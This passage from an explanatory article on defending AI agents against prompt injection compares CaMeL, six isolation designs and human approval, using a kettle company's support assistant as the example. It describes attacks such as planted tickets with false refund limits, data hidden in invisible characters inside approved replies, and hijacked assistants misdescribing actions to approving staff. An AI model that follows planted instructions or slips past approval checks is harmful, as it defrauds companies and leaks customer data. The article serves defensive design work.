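Protecting each agent separately therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, and multi-CaMeL adds protection mainly against an attacker who knows about the weakness. Multi-CaMeL again reduced the number of tasks completed, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. This is encouraging for the whole approach, because a better planner is more likely to foresee what a task will need.

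### Six simpler designs

Many applications don't need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow the principle to different degrees. The examples in the table apply them to the company's assistant.

| Design | How the company could use it | What an attacker can still do |
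|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending an order link, and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any tickets | Change what a planned email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and answers only yes or no, and software adds up the answers | Get the attacker's own ticket miscounted |
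| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads tickets and stores values that the planning model can't see | Change those values |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values and influence which of the program's branches runs |
| Context-minimisation | Software turns a customer's question into a database search, then deletes the question before the model writes a reply | Plant text in the search results |

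Map-reduce suits the manager who wants a summary of the week's complaints. If each model sees only one ticket and can answer only "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether the kettle leaked, an instruction planted in one ticket can't affect the answers for the others. The manager loses the detail that a free-text summary would give.

One of their case studies is a support chatbot for a furniture shop, for which they recommend the action-selector and context-minimisation designs. They consider planted text a low risk there because the chatbot retrieves only internal documents, not product reviews. If an employee did plant something, the shop could presumably find out who did it. The kettle company searches customers' tickets, so it would need one of the other designs for any task that involves reading them.

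The case studies also describe what can go wrong. An assistant that has committed to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public folder, because harmless commands can combine into harmful ones. A database assistant that never reads its query results can't tell whether they answer the question. These conclusions come from reasoning about hypothetical applications, without measured success rates, but most follow directly from what each design lets the model see and do.

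### Harm within the permitted limits

Code can block actions the assistant should never take, but actions that are sometimes right are much harder to control this way. If the assistant's job is to answer from tickets, a planted ticket with a false returns limit can still produce a false answer under any of these designs. CaMeL would tag the false limit as coming from a customer, but the tag helps only if the software uses it, for example by showing staff the source.

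An attacker can also abuse the contents of an approved action. If the plan is to reply to a customer, the software will allow a reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a planted email that makes an assistant send its reply to the correct recipient, but with sensitive information hidden in the text using characters that don't appear on the screen.

Refunds pose the same difficulty. If the assistant may refund up to $25 per order, an attacker with 400 accounts could collect $10,000 through refunds that each stay within the limit, so the company also needs a daily limit on total refunds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which specific actions are authorised. The refund tool's password likewise doesn't show which refunds the company would approve.

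The company can move some of this judgement into code, which can check that an order exists, that the shop delivered it within the last 30 days and that nobody has already refunded it. Code can't check whether the kettle leaks, so the model or a member of staff still has to decide that. Within the limits, it therefore still matters how well the model resists manipulation and how accurate its documents are. Defensive fine-tuning might reduce the number of bad refunds from ten a day to one, while the limit on the daily total caps the losses on a bad day.

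### Asking a person first

Most of these rules and designs fall back on human approval when the software can't decide. If a person catches a fraction c of the harmful actions, the expected loss becomes

p × (1 − c) × D

With p at 1% and D at $50,000, a clerk who catches 90% of harmful emails would cut the expected loss from $500 to $50 per planted ticket. This assumes that the clerk keeps reading the emails. If the assistant asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the clerk will see a malicious one about every 50 days, after clicking "yes" nearly 10,000 times.

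People who are asked to approve every action predictably stop checking. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default when Invariant Labs tested it, but many users had already chosen "Always Allow". Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Products are also asking for approval less often. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans for Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, the agent works without asking the user to approve every step.

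A careful person can miss an attack too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that most users don't understand technical commands, that an email is much harder to review by voice than on a screen, and that nobody can see data hidden in invisible characters. An attacker may also make the harmful action look routine. If the clerk relies on the assistant's summary to approve an action, a hijacked assistant can describe a message to a stranger as a reply to the customer.

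The company can make approval more reliable by having ordinary software build the approval request. The request should show the real recipient, the full text with any invisible characters removed, and which parts came from a ticket. The company should also require approval only for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as changing the bank account for a refund or sending a file to a new address. If there are only three or four requests a day, the clerk has time to phone the customer.
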